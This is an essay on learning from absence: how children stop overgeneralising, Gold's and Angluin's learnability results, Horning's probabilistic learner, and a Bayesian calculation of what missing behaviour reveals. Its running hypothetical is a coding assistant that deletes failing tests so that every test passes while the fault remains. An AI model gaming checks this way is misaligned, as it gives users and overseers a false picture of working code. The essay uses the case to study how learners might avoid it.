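# Learning from absence: whether behaviour missing from expert data can serve as a negative training signal

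## Overgeneralisation and the evidence that could correct it

Learning from absence means treating what never occurs in a set of examples as evidence about what should not occur. Linguists have argued about it for decades, because children learn which sentences are wrong although hardly anyone tells them. The same problem arises in machine learning when engineers train a system to copy experts, which is called imitation learning. The system learns from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of an expert's behaviour with no labels on the alternatives. It learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The demonstrations cover only some of the situations the system will encounter, so it has to generalise, and it can generalise too far.

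Overgeneralisation means applying a learned pattern to cases where it does not hold. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on recorded sessions of expert programmers. The experts often delete things, such as unused functions and out-of-date files, but they never delete a failing automated test, a small program that checks whether the main code does what it should. When a test fails, they repair the fault. The assistant may still learn that it can delete whatever stands in the way of a clean result. If it then deletes a failing test, every remaining test passes but the fault is still there.

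The recordings contain no deleted tests, and there are at least three possible explanations. The experts may have avoided deleting failing tests because doing so is wrong. They may have had no reason to delete one, since programmers properly do so when the feature a test checks no longer exists, and perhaps no such case came up. Or the sample may be too small. If experts delete a test once in a thousand failures, a few dozen failures would probably include no deletions. The assistant receives the same files in all three cases, but a ban on deletion would be correct only in the first.

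Researchers on language learning distinguish three kinds of evidence. Positive evidence consists of examples of what is allowed or correct. Demonstrations fit this description only roughly, since experts also make mistakes. Direct negative evidence is an explicit signal that a particular behaviour is wrong, such as a parent's correction or a reviewer's label on a bad edit. With indirect negative evidence, the learner had reason to expect a behaviour, it did not occur, and the learner infers that it is wrong.

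A learner with only positive evidence has trouble correcting a rule that is too broad. Clark and Lappin, in *Another look at indirect negative evidence*, observe that no correct example directly contradicts such a rule, a difficulty that Gold formalised in a well-known 1967 theorem. If the assistant's policy permits both repairing the code and deleting the test, every recorded repair is consistent with the policy. A million more repairs would not correct it unless the learner also took account of the absence of deletions.

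### Children who overgeneralise and then stop

Children also overgeneralise from the language they hear, and they later stop. Many English verbs work both with and without an object, as in "the ball rolled" and "John rolled the ball". *The roles of entrenchment, preemption and semantics*, a study of how children recover from overgeneralisation, traces their errors to hearing enough of these pairs to assume that other verbs work the same way. A child then says "John laughed Sarah" to mean that John made Sarah laugh. Adults understand such sentences at once but would never say them.

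The fullest record of these errors comes from the psycholinguist Melissa Bowerman, who followed the speech of her two daughters, C and E, in diary notes and tape recordings. *The Acquisition of the English Causative Alternation*, by Bowerman and Croft, analyses the errors in which the girls gave a causative meaning to a verb or adjective that does not take one. The errors began at around age two, were most frequent between about three and five, continued at a lower rate until about twelve and then essentially disappeared. C made 225 recorded errors across 79 forms, and E made 92 across 54. At four, E asked about a toy monster that shines in the dark, "Can I glow him?" C also misused "laugh" in this way, and at seven she said of a magician with his scarves that "he disappeared the green one".

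Not knowing the right word does not explain these errors. C used "stay" to mean "keep" or "leave" (as in keeping a door open) at least 43 times between the ages of two and ten, long after she knew both verbs and usually chose them. In several cases the error appeared only when the correct verb was already well established in the child's speech. Steady correction was not what ended the errors, since adults' explicit correction of children is, in Bowerman and Croft's words, "rare and unsystematic".

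The sample is narrow, since it consists of two sisters whose mother was a linguist, and the note-taking was selective. Bowerman and Croft acknowledge that the diary was more likely to include a strange causative than an ordinary "make it fall", so it overstates the proportion of the girls' causatives that were errors. This bias has less effect on the evidence that the errors lasted a long time and eventually stopped.

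Steven Pinker, in his 1989 book *Learnability and Cognition*, proposed that the child's rule is never too broad and so never needs correcting. On this view, a child extends a pattern only within narrow classes of meaning, and only after hearing some verb of that class alternate. A child who has heard "roll" used both with and without an object may extend the pattern to "bounce", which also describes a manner of moving, but not to "fall", which describes a direction. Pinker attributed the errors that do occur to momentary improvisation or to a mistaken understanding of a verb's meaning, neither of which leaves a faulty rule behind.

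The diary fits this account badly. Both girls made errors throughout the classes of verbs that Pinker's narrow rules exclude. The errors continued for years with "go", "come" and "disappear", which the girls otherwise used exactly as adults do, so it is hard to see what they had misunderstood. In an experiment, Brooks and Tomasello taught children invented verbs and tried to elicit the causative use. Children of two and a half extended a verb for spinning and a verb for ascending equally readily, and only children from about four and a half held back more with the verb for ascending. Bowerman and Croft doubt that verb meaning explains the older children's restraint, because the experimenter pushed the spinning object directly but moved the rising one by pulling a rope. The youngest children's lack of restraint is still awkward for a theory in which the limits are there from the start.

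Bowerman (1983), in *How do children avoid constructing an overly general grammar*, points out that children make errors that should be impossible under the inborn constraints some theorists proposed, yet they still arrive at the adult grammar. They must therefore have some way of narrowing rules that are too broad. This removes the main premise of the argument for the constraints, which was that without them, a child who hears only correct sentences would end up with a grammar that is too general. Bowerman's argument doesn't identify how children narrow their rules, but it does establish that a learner can recover from an overly broad rule with little explicit correction.

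### Baker's paradox

The linguist C. L. Baker set out the underlying problem in 1979. According to the blog post *Baker's Paradox I* (2014), he asked how a person's early experience of a language determines their adult intuitions about it. His best-known examples are verbs of giving and telling. "Tell" allows both "John told a story to Bill" and "John told Bill a story", and "promise" works the same way. "Donate" allows "John donated a painting to the museum" but not "John donated the museum a painting". Children hear many verbs that allow both orders, and the problem is to explain what stops them from treating "donate" the same way.

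Yang (2015), in *Negative Knowledge from Positive Evidence*, describes both halves of the paradox. The child cannot rely on being told that the sentence is bad, because no one reliably says so. The child also cannot assume that every unheard form is bad, because that would rule out most of what people say in a lifetime, which is new. The coding assistant faces the same two problems. A policy that repeated only recorded actions would never delete a failing test, but it would also be useless on any project the experts had not worked on.

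Never having heard a form cannot by itself explain why speakers reject it, as two verbs discussed in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (Leong and Linzen, 2024) show. English speakers reject "One hour was lasted by the meeting" but accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", although they have very probably never heard either verb in the passive. "Defenestrate", to throw someone out of a window, is a rare verb, and only about one utterance in ten is passive.

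Inborn knowledge cannot fully explain how speakers know these exceptions, because the exceptions differ between languages. English does not allow "A new car is had by John", but Leong and Linzen note that Kinyarwanda allows a sentence that translates as "Two buttons are had by the shirt". Speakers of each language must have learned its restrictions from what they heard.

The restriction is also less sharp than the textbook examples suggest. Leong and Linzen asked 84 English speakers to rate sentences from 0 to 100, then excluded 24 who misjudged more than 15 of the filler sentences. Across all verbs, active sentences averaged 88.5 and passive ones 66.4. In the frame "Seventeen minutes was ... by her speech", ratings for "lasted" clustered near zero, while those for "took" covered the whole scale. Ratings for "required" fell into two groups, as if some speakers accepted the sentence and others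 did not. Speakers may therefore have no shared judgement about a verb like "require" for a learner to recover, and expert programmers presumably differ over some of their habits in the same way.

Two differences could explain why speakers judge passives of "last" and "defenestrate" differently, even though the number of passives they have heard does not. The first is frequency. "Last" is very common in active sentences, so a passive would have had many chances to appear, whereas "defenestrate" is so rare in any form that a missing passive is no surprise. The second is meaning. The editor undergoes something in being thrown out of a window, but an hour undergoes nothing when a meeting lasts that long. These differences tend to occur together in ordinary English, so it is hard to tell from speakers' judgments alone which one explains the contrast.

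### Expected and missing

Noam Chomsky suggested the idea behind most later work on the subject in a short 1981 passage that Clark and Lappin quote. If certain structures don't appear in fairly simple expressions "where they would expect to be found", a learner might reasonably assume that the grammar excludes them. The learner would then have a kind of negative evidence without being corrected. Chomsky's suggestion was informal, and according to Clark and Lappin, linguists widely accepted it for years without building it into a formal model of learning.

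Whether a behaviour's absence counts as evidence against it depends almost entirely on whether the behaviour was expected. Nearly every sentence in the language and nearly every action a programmer could take is missing from the data, so absence alone can't distinguish what is disallowed from what merely wasn't observed. An expectation requires situations in which the behaviour could have occurred and some idea of how often it would have occurred there if it were allowed.

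Clark and Lappin give the example of a child who has heard thousands of sentences like "I am happy" and "He is happy", but never one like "He am happy". If the sample is large enough and there is some regularity in how sentences arise, the child can first conclude that sentences like "He am happy" are improbable, because otherwise some would have turned up. The child then compares that low probability with the high probability of the near-identical "He is happy" and concludes that grammar explains the difference. The comparison is necessary because a long grammatical sentence may be rarer than a short mistake, and children do hear some mistakes. Neither a low probability nor a single occurrence is therefore enough to determine whether a form is allowed.

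The same reasoning applies to the deleted test. A thousand recorded sessions in which no test failed contain no information about whether deleting a failing test is acceptable, however expert the programmers. Five hundred failures do provide evidence if the experts were free to delete the test each time, deletion would have been quicker, and they always repaired the code instead, because a programmer who saw nothing wrong with deletion would probably have done it occasionally. Which situations should count is still an open question. For language there are two rival answers, entrenchment (every use of a word in its familiar patterns counts against the missing pattern) and preemption (only uses of a competing pattern with the same meaning count).

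### Information in the data and its use in training

The absence of a behaviour from expert demonstrations can correct a learner only if it carries information and a training procedure can use that information without suppressing good behaviour along with bad. Whether it carries information depends on how many opportunities the experts had to show the behaviour and how likely they were to take them. The demonstrations may contain evidence against deleting failing tests, but a procedure that penalised everything missing from them would still do a great deal of damage, because most of what is missing is harmless.

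Yang measured this kind of error for one rule about English adjectives. "Asleep" and "afraid" can follow a verb, as in "the cat is asleep", but can't come before a noun, as in "the asleep cat". One proposal is that children learn this from paraphrase, so if they hear "the cat that is asleep" but never "the asleep cat", they conclude that the second is not allowed. Yang applied the rule to about 180,000 utterances by adults to children. In relative clauses of the form "that is ...", 46 adjectives occurred, 18 of which never occurred before a noun. The rule would ban all 18 from that position. The ban is correct for six of them, but the other twelve, including "careful", "jolly" and "washable", are acceptable before a noun.

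In training terms, each of those twelve is a false negative, an acceptable behaviour that the procedure treats as wrong because the expert data lack it. (Yang counts banned adjectives and so calls them false positives.) Even in a larger corpus of 4.3 million words, about what some children hear in a year, eight of the twelve never appeared before a noun. The rule also failed to ban nine of the twelve "asleep"-type adjectives in the smaller corpus, all of which it should have banned. Requiring more evidence before each ban would prevent some of the wrong bans, but most adjectives occur in such a relative clause once or not at all, so a stricter rule would have almost no evidence to use.

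These figures are evidence against one rule and one kind of opportunity, and a different choice of opportunities might work better. Yang takes them as a reason to look for another explanation. He argues that children can group "asleep" with words like "here" and "out" from positive evidence, because adults say "sound asleep" and "right here" but not "right new". On his account, children then apply to "asleep" the ban on putting words like "here" before a noun. If he is right, some knowledge that seems to come from absence has another source. Similarly, a coding assistant could learn not to delete failing tests without inferring anything from the absence of deletions, because its experts treat failing tests like error reports, which they also investigate and do not erase.

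## Checking whether correct examples alone can rule out too broad a rule

Yang's counts come from finite corpora, so they leave open whether more correct examples would solve the problem. Learning theorists have studied the extreme case, in which the learner receives endless correct examples and no corrections. E. Mark Gold published the founding analysis in 1967. His abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, defines a learning problem by a class of possible languages and a method of presenting information about the unknown one, and whether correct examples are enough depends on both.

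In this mathematics, a language is any set of strings, and the strings need not be sentences. For the coding assistant, each string could describe a situation and an action, and the language would be the set of acceptable combinations. A rule that is too broad would then contain all the acceptable combinations and some unacceptable ones, such as deleting a test because it fails.

### Gold's game

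Gold's setting is a game between an adversary and a learner, both of whom know the class of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one language, K, from the class and lists its members one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every member eventually appears. After each example, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is K. It has no deadline, and it doesn't have to know that it has reached the right answer. A class is identifiable in the limit if a single learner succeeds for every K in the class and every order of presentation.

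Because every example comes from K, none can contradict a guess that contains all of K and more, just as no recorded repair contradicts a policy that also permits deletion. A guess that omits part of K is easier to correct, because the adversary must eventually show one of the missing members. One possible strategy is therefore to guess the narrowest language that fits the examples and widen it only when a new example requires it.

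Gold proved that no strategy, including this one, works for a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. One such class consists of all finite sets of whole numbers and the set of all whole numbers. The adversary first shows the number 1 repeatedly. This is a valid way to list the set {1}, so a learner that can identify every finite set must eventually guess {1}. The adversary then shows 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then 3 until it guesses {1, 2, 3}, and so on. The complete list is a valid presentation of all the whole numbers, but the learner keeps returning to finite sets and never settles. A learner that switches to the infinite set and stays there succeeds on this list, but it fails whenever K is the finite set it had seen so far.

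Psychologists and philosophers have drawn large conclusions from this result. Johnson (2004) sets out the usual argument that, if children receive no negative information, something else must keep them from adopting a more expressive language than the one around them, most plausibly an innate ability specific to language. Many people regard Gold's theorem as the mathematical form of this argument. However, the theorem is about classes of languages, not individual languages. A class that contains only English is trivially learnable, since the learner can name English before hearing a word. To apply the theorem to children, one must show that the languages a child could consider form an unlearnable class and that the child has to cope with an adversary.

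### Angluin's condition

According to the survey *Inductive Inference and Language Learning*, many researchers concluded from Gold's theorem that no interesting class was learnable from correct examples, and work on the subject declined for almost a decade. Dana Angluin changed that by proving that one rich class, the pattern languages, is learnable. A pattern language contains every string that can be made by filling the gaps in a template. In 1980 she also found the exact condition that separates learnable classes from unlearnable ones.

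Her condition is that each language L in the class has a finite subset T, known as a tell-tale, such that no language in the class contains T and is a proper subset of L. After seeing all of T, the learner can safely guess L. If K is another language that contains T, then K has at least one member outside L, and the adversary will eventually have to show it. If the learner is a computer program, there must also be a procedure that lists the members of each tell-tale.

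In the class made up of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, the number 6 alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6. The only sets in the class that contain 6 are the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and none of these is a proper subset of the multiples of 6. A learner can therefore take the greatest common divisor of the examples so far and guess its multiples. If K is the even numbers and the list begins 12, 8, 6, the learner guesses the multiples of 12, then of 4, then of 2, and its guess never changes again.

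Another class contains the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all positive whole numbers. The infinite set has no tell-tale, because any finite collection of examples from it has a largest number n, and the smaller set {1, 2, ..., n} also contains them all. This class leaves out most finite sets, but it is just as unlearnable as the one in Gold's theorem.

A coding assistant that only has to choose between "repair the code" and "repair the code or delete the test" does not face this obstacle. One recorded deletion is a tell-tale for the broader rule, so the assistant can assume the narrower rule until it sees a deletion. Any finite set of candidate rules can be learned in a similar way. The obstacle arises when the candidates include "deletion is acceptable in any project" and an infinite series of rules that allow deletion only in the first project, only in the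 first two, and so on. No finite set of recordings can then show that deletion is acceptable in every project, because one of the more limited rules would also fit them.

The cautious learner starts with the narrow rule and waits for examples that require a broader one, so it never overgeneralises. It doesn't treat the absence of deletions as evidence. Pinker's picture of the child is similar, and both have trouble explaining the errors in Bowerman's diaries. Clark and Lappin object to models that require every guess to stay within the target language, because children's guesses clearly do not.

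### Labelled errors and the adversary's freedom

Gold also considered a game in which the adversary presents every possible string and correctly labels each one as inside or outside K. Every countable class, meaning one whose languages can be put in a numbered list, is then learnable. The learner goes down the list and guesses the first language that agrees with all the labels so far. Only finitely many languages come before K, and each differs from K on at least one string. The label on that string eventually rules the language out, whether it is too narrow or too broad.

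Without the labels, the same procedure can get stuck on a language that is too broad. Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, explains why no ordering of the candidates can prevent this. An infinite language has only finitely many candidates before it in the list. It has infinitely many finite subsets, so in a class that contains them all, most come after it. When one of these is the right answer, the learner reaches the infinite language first and never moves past it, because it fits every example too.

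Much of the problem comes from the adversary's control over the order of examples. A learner that has seen a million failing tests repaired and none deleted cannot infer anything from the missing deletions, because the adversary may be saving them for later. Clark and Lappin's central criticism of Gold's model is that it requires success on every order, even one chosen to mislead the learner, and so forces the learner to ignore frequency. People who talk to children are not adversaries. They use their knowledge of the language to produce the examples, which gives a learner some reason to treat frequencies as informative. The same is true of expert programmers, whose recorded actions depend on the judgement the assistant is supposed to acquire.

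Gold found that restricting the adversary could help the learner more than providing examples labelled as incorrect. Horning reports that Gold studied lists of correct examples generated by a primitive recursive function, a simple kind of program. These lists were more useful to the learner than any of the labelled presentations Gold considered, because the learner can look for the program that generated the list and so learn from the order of the examples.

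### Random examples

Horning assumed that the examples are drawn independently at random from one of the candidate grammars, rather than chosen by an adversary. The candidates are stochastic grammars, which assign a fixed probability to each choice between rules and so determine how often each string occurs as well as which strings are possible. The learner gives each grammar G a starting probability P(G), usually higher for simpler grammars. After seeing a sample S, it guesses the grammar with the largest P(G) × P(S | G), where P(S | G) is the probability that G would produce S.

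Horning's worked example uses ten strings of the letters a and b, among them "b", "aa", "abba" and "bbaba", with 32 letters in all. One candidate grammar allows every string of a's and b's. A second allows only strings with an even number of a's, and all ten examples fit it. The permissive grammar is simpler, and Horning's measure of simplicity makes it 256 times as probable before the examples are counted. But each letter of the sample contributes a factor of 1/4 to the sample's probability under the permissive grammar and 1/3 under the restrictive one. Over 32 letters this difference outweighs the initial advantage, and Horning calculates that the restrictive grammar ends up about 44 times as probable. He rounded along the way, and the exact figure is nearer 39. The permissive grammar is less probable in the end because some of its probability went to strings with an odd number of a's,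 which did not occur. This is an example of the size principle, by which a narrower rule that fits a random sample becomes more probable relative to a broader one.

Horning proved that the method works for any countable class of such grammars. As the sample grows, the probability of a wrong guess falls below any chosen bound. (If several grammars produce identical frequencies, the right answer is the one with the highest starting probability.) The starting probabilities affect only how long this takes, provided that none of them is zero. The draws don't have to be strictly independent, as long as the frequency of each string converges to its probability. The class may contain all the finite languages as well as infinite ones, a combination that no learner can succeed on in Gold's game. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi describe a similar later result, in which a learner recovers the exact probabilistic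 model behind a wide class of languages from samples alone.

Random sampling alone does not produce this result. According to Clark and Lappin, Angluin proved in 1988 that random draws change nothing if the learner has no information about the probabilities. Suppose the learner knows only that strings in K have some probability above zero and all other strings have none. If a string does not appear in n draws, its probability is probably below about 1/n, but it could still be above zero. An adversary who can no longer choose the order of the examples can therefore still hide a string by making it extremely rare.

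For example, the class might contain {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all whole numbers. If {1} is the right answer, a successful learner must be likely to guess it after some number of draws, say a thousand. The adversary chooses the infinite set but makes every number except 1 so improbable that a thousand draws will probably contain only 1s. The learner then probably guesses {1}, which is wrong. By making 3 and all later numbers rarer still, the adversary can ensure that the learner will probably guess {1, 2} at some larger sample size, and so on for every larger finite set in the class.

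A learner that knows something about the probabilities can draw conclusions from absence. *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) describes a simple learner that works if it can calculate a minimum probability for any string in any language. For example, if a language would produce a particular string with a probability of at least one in a thousand per draw, the learner can reject that language after a hundred thousand draws without the string.

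Clark and Lappin argue that human languages must have some minimum of this sort. Children hear occasional mistakes, so a probability above zero can't be what makes a sentence grammatical. But children still learn from unlabelled sentences, and they couldn't tell two languages apart if both produced the same frequencies, so different languages must produce different frequencies. Clark and Lappin conclude that there must be a probability threshold above which a sentence is grammatical. The threshold can vary between sentences, for instance by falling exponentially with length, since long sentences are rare even when they are correct. The child can then learn from a sentence's absence only if the sentence would be frequent if it were grammatical.

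This argument depends on the assumption that children learn from the sentences alone. If they also use the situations in which people speak, or listeners' reactions, the frequencies need not determine the language. The argument also doesn't transfer to the coding assistant, because it starts from the known fact that children succeed, and nobody can assume in advance that an assistant will recover the experts' rule from recordings.

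Horning gives a case in which even unlimited data would mislead the learner. If the source systematically leaves out strings of even length, the learner cannot tell whether the grammar excludes them. Recordings of programmers would have the same defect, however many there were, if they all came from projects in which programmers never retired a feature.

### Producing correct behaviour without identifying the rule

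An assistant may not need to know exactly which actions are acceptable, as long as it takes only acceptable ones. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this easier task, which they called generation in the limit. The adversary lists the members of K as in Gold's game, but the learner responds to each example with a string instead of naming a language. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to K and has not yet appeared. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this is possible for every countable class of infinite languages, including classes that no learner can identify.

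Generation is easier because the learner can stay well inside K and never find out where its boundary lies. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) reports that Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their own algorithm at first produces a wide range of strings, some outside K, and loses part of that range as it becomes more accurate. A coding assistant could similarly confine itself to a few kinds of repair. It would then never delete a failing test, even one that a good programmer would remove.

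Kalavasis and colleagues asked whether a learner could achieve both accuracy and full breadth, eventually producing all the unseen members of K and nothing else. Its examples are random draws from an unknown distribution that gives some probability to every member of K and none to anything outside it. They proved that for most classes, no generator in a large family can cover all of K without also producing some strings outside it. This family includes models that write text one small piece at a time. If the learner also receives labelled examples of strings outside K, it can achieve both accuracy and breadth for every countable class.

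The result makes Baker's paradox precise. When a learner knows nothing about how often each acceptable behaviour should appear, correct examples can't in general prevent it from both banning acceptable behaviours and permitting unacceptable ones.

### Detecting errors in a model's output

Another possibility is to let a model generalise freely and train a separate program to catch its mistakes. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) analyses this approach for hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. In the paper's game, K is the set of true statements and G is the set of statements the model can produce. The detector receives the members of K one by one, and at each step it can also check whether particular statements belong to G. It must settle on the right answer to whether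 G contains anything outside K.

Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector exists for a class of languages exactly when the class is identifiable in Gold's sense. A program that has identified K can act as a detector by going through the members of G and checking whether each belongs to K. Conversely, a program with a detector can identify K by testing every candidate language as if it were a model's output. It picks the first candidate on a numbered list that contains all the examples so far and that the detector does not flag as going outside K. A candidate that is too narrow eventually fails to contain an example, and the detector eventually flags one that is too broad, so the program identifies K.

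Angluin's condition therefore determines which classes allow detection from correct examples. (Karbasi and colleagues give the multiples of each whole number as a class with no detector, but this must be a mistake, since the class meets Angluin's condition. Their theorem doesn't depend on the example.) If the detector instead receives every possible statement, labelled true or false, detection is possible for every countable class. The detector only has to check whether any statement labelled "false" belongs to G.

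Karbasi and colleagues add that their results also hold for randomly drawn examples. This is compatible with Horning's result, because the two make different assumptions about how examples are drawn. Horning's learner identifies the right grammar from random correct examples, and a detector could then use that grammar to check a model's output. The learner has information about how often each candidate grammar would produce each string, so if a string is missing, that counts against any grammar that would produce it often. Karbasi and colleagues instead use techniques from Kalavasis and colleagues, where the learner must succeed under any distribution that gives every member of K some probability. An adversary can then make a true statement so rare that its absence is not evidence that it is false. Karbasi and colleagues describe expert feedback on errors as fundamentally necessary for detection,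 but this holds only where the learner lacks such information about frequencies.

### Finite data and approximate success

A guarantee of success in the limit doesn't specify how many examples a learner needs before we can trust it. Kalavasis and colleagues measure how fast a learner improves by requiring its probability of error after n examples to stay below C × R(c × n), where the function R shrinks towards zero. The constants C and c may depend on the unknown distribution. So even if R shrinks exponentially, the learner might need a hundred examples or a hundred billion, and we can't tell which in advance.

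A learner can also do well in practice even when identification in the limit is impossible. In Gold's game, a learner fails if its final guess includes even one wrong string, just as it would if the guess were wrong everywhere. Computer scientists later turned to a less strict standard, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in the 1980s. It requires a high probability of a small error after a reasonable number of examples. *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021) presents the limitations of Gold's definition as motivation for some of the choices in the PAC definition.

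The looser standard can hide overgeneralisation, as Clark and Lappin show by splitting the error in two. If T is the target language and H is the learner's guess, then P(T \ H) is the probability of drawing a correct string that the guess excludes, and P(H \ T) is the probability of drawing an incorrect string that the guess allows. If incorrect strings never occur in the data, P(H \ T) is always zero, so a learner that accepts every possible string has no error. Finding the same fault in a coding assistant would require testing its rule on actions the experts did not take.

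Computation is a further limit, even for the positive results. Horning's learner has to consider every grammar at least as simple as the one it chooses. For the small grammar in his example, that meant between several hundred and a few thousand candidates, of which only about 20 fitted the ten strings. He expected millions or billions for grammars two or three times as complex, and he had to eliminate unsuitable candidates in advance to keep the running time to a few minutes.

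## Calculating how much an absence tells

Horning's learner has so much to compute because it compares whole grammars. Working out whether experts forbid one particular behaviour takes only a short calculation, given an estimate of how often they would show the behaviour if they had no objection to it.

Suppose that programmers who saw nothing wrong with deleting a failing test would do so in a fraction p of failures, and that each failure is independent of the others. The probability that they delete no tests in n failures is then (1 − p)^n. If deletion is forbidden and nobody breaks the rule, the probability of no deletions is 1. By Bayes' rule, the learner should multiply its starting odds that deletion is forbidden by the ratio of the second probability to the first, 1/(1 − p)^n.

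With p = 0.01 and 300 failures, (1 − p)^n is 0.049 and the ratio is about 20. A learner that starts with even odds that deletion is forbidden therefore ends with odds of about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. With 30 failures, (1 − p)^n is 0.74, and the probability rises only from 50% to 57%.

The rarer an acceptable behaviour would be, the more opportunities the learner needs. The table gives the number of opportunities, all without the behaviour, that would make a learner 95% sure of a ban. (Which situations count as opportunities is a separate question.)

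| Rate if the behaviour is acceptable | Starting from even odds | Starting from odds of 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 28 | 72 |
| 1 in 100 | 293 | 752 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,943 | 7,546 |

The calculation still works if experts sometimes break their own rules. Suppose they would delete a failing test by mistake once in a thousand failures if deletion were banned, and once in a hundred if it were acceptable. The absence of deletions in 300 failures then favours a ban by 15 to 1, instead of the 20 to 1 it would be if experts never broke the ban. Even if the recordings included one deletion, a learner that started from even odds would put the probability of a ban at about 60%, because experts who considered deletion acceptable would have made about three.

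The assumption of independence matters more. Suppose the 300 failures come from ten programmers with 30 each, and that if deletion is acceptable, only one programmer in ten ever does it, in a tenth of their failures. The average rate is still one in a hundred, but the probability of seeing no deletions rises from 5% to 37%, because a group of ten often includes nobody with the habit. A learner that started at even odds would then be only 73% sure that deletion is banned. More recordings of the same ten people could not raise this above 74%, so the learner needs data from more programmers.

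### Behaviours that are missing by chance

Starting with even odds makes sense for a question that somebody already has reason to ask. An engineer who wonders whether experts avoid deleting failing tests probably suspects that they do. When a program searches the recordings for everything the experts never did, there is no prior reason to suspect that they avoided most of what it finds, so even odds are less suitable.

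Suppose there are 10,000 acceptable behaviours, each with 300 opportunities to occur and a 1% chance of occurring at each one. About 490 of them will be absent by chance. If another 100 behaviours are forbidden and never occur, about 590 will be absent in total. Only 17% of those are forbidden, so a procedure that penalised every absent behaviour would mostly penalise acceptable ones.

Each absence still multiplies the odds of a ban by 20, but the starting odds are now 1 to 100, so an absence raises them to only 1 to 5. Yang's rule for adjectives had a similar problem, since only six of the 18 adjectives it banned should have been banned.

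More data can overcome poor starting odds. With about 750 opportunities for each behaviour, only about five of the 10,000 acceptable ones would still be absent, and 95% of the absent behaviours would actually be banned. Although the starting odds were a hundred times worse, the learner needs only about two and a half times as much data, because each opportunity that passes without a behaviour multiplies the odds that it is banned. This works only if every acceptable behaviour is reasonably common.

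### The size principle

The same reasoning can compare whole rules. Suppose a narrow rule permits eight responses to a failing test, all changes to the code, and a broad rule permits those plus eight ways of altering or removing the test. If experts choose at random from the permitted responses, a given change to the code has a probability of 1/8 under the narrow rule and 1/16 under the broad one. A set of n recordings that all show changes to the code is therefore 2^n times as probable under the narrow rule, or 32 times as probable for five recordings. This advantage for the narrower rule is called the size principle, and it also favoured Horning's restrictive grammar.

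The figure of 32 can also be derived from the absence calculation. Under the broad rule, half of all responses should involve the test, so the probability that five recordings include no such response is (1/2)^5, or 1/32. The number of responses a rule permits therefore matters only because it affects how often the extra ones should appear. If the broad rule permitted just one extra response, p would be 1/9, and the learner would need 30 recordings to reach 32 to 1. If it permitted all eight but experts used them in only one failure in a hundred, five recordings would favour the narrow rule by only 1.05 to 1.

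The principle also requires the examples to be drawn from the cases the rule permits. Hsu and Griffiths (2016) call this strong sampling in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*. Under weak sampling, the examples are chosen without regard to the rule, and the learner only finds out whether each one is acceptable.

Suppose a manager picks five responses from a textbook and asks an expert whether each is acceptable. If all five are changes to the code, the expert will approve them whether or not the expert's rule also allows deletion. The approvals have a probability of 1 under both rules, so they favour neither, and 5,000 more of the same kind would make no difference. Deletions are missing because the manager didn't ask about them. The manager could have found out which rule is right by asking about deletion once.

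Recordings of ordinary work are closer to strong sampling, though experts don't choose at random from everything they consider acceptable. A training set compiled from approved examples may be closer to weak sampling, even if every example is correct.

### Learning what "one" refers to

In *Learning the unlearnable*, Regier and Gahl (2004) used the size principle to answer an argument that some grammatical knowledge must be inborn. The argument is about sentences such as "I'll play with this red ball and you can play with that one." Adults understand "one" to mean "red ball", but a child might think it means only "ball".

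Lidz, Waxman and Freedman had argued in 2003 that children could not learn the right interpretation from sentences like this. Every red ball is also a ball, so whenever the right interpretation fits the situation, the wrong one fits too. They showed that children hear almost no sentences that would rule out the wrong interpretation. Yet 18-month-olds behaved as if they knew the right one. Lidz and his co-authors concluded that children never consider the wrong interpretation, because part of this knowledge is innate.

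Regier and Gahl reply that the two interpretations lead to different expectations. If "one" meant only "ball", people should sometimes use it for a ball of another colour after mentioning a red ball. They never do, and this absence counts against the "ball" interpretation, which is wrong but consistent with every sentence the child hears.

Their model considers four hypotheses. In one, "one" means "red ball". In the other three it means "ball", and these differ only in the phrase's grammatical structure. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 25%, and balls come in two colours. If "one" means "red ball", it refers to a red ball every time. Under each of the other hypotheses, it does so half the time, so the probability of n red balls in a row is (1/2)^n. After five sentences in which "one" refers to a red ball, the probability of the right hypothesis, "red ball", is 1/(1 + 3/32), or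 91%. With more colours, the model learns faster.

Children appear to hear enough of these sentences. Lidz and his colleagues found 31 in 164 hours of recorded conversation with two children, or about one every 5.3 hours. At that rate, a child would hear five in about 26.5 hours of conversation.

The speed of learning depends heavily on the assumption about colours. Someone who has just mentioned a red ball may well mean another red ball next, even if "one" only means "ball". If a ball of another colour came up one time in ten, five sentences would raise the probability of the right hypothesis from 25% to only 36%. Reaching 91% would take 33 sentences, or about 175 hours of conversation. A child could still hear that much fairly soon, so the answer to Lidz and his co-authors still holds, but five sentences is not a realistic estimate.

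Regier and Gahl acknowledge other simplifications. The model has a perfect memory, ignores sentences in which "one" means just the noun, and has only four hypotheses to choose from. The small set of hypotheses might seem to concede that learners need inborn limits. Regier and Gahl answer that any learner needs limits of some kind, and that the dispute is over whether those limits are specific to grammar. A preference for narrow hypotheses is not specific to grammar, because it follows from calculating how probable the examples are under each hypothesis.

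The model does refute one premise of the argument, that evidence consistent with several hypotheses can't help a learner choose between them. Regier and Gahl find the same premise in earlier work, including Pinker's 1989 book. Unlike the cautious learner in Gold's game, their learner considers every hypothesis from the start and gradually abandons those that are too broad, so it could make errors like those in Bowerman's diaries and later stop making them.

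### How people interpret a missing sentence

If the size principle describes human learning, people should draw different conclusions from the same examples depending on where they think the examples came from. Hsu and Griffiths tested this prediction with an invented language in *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*.

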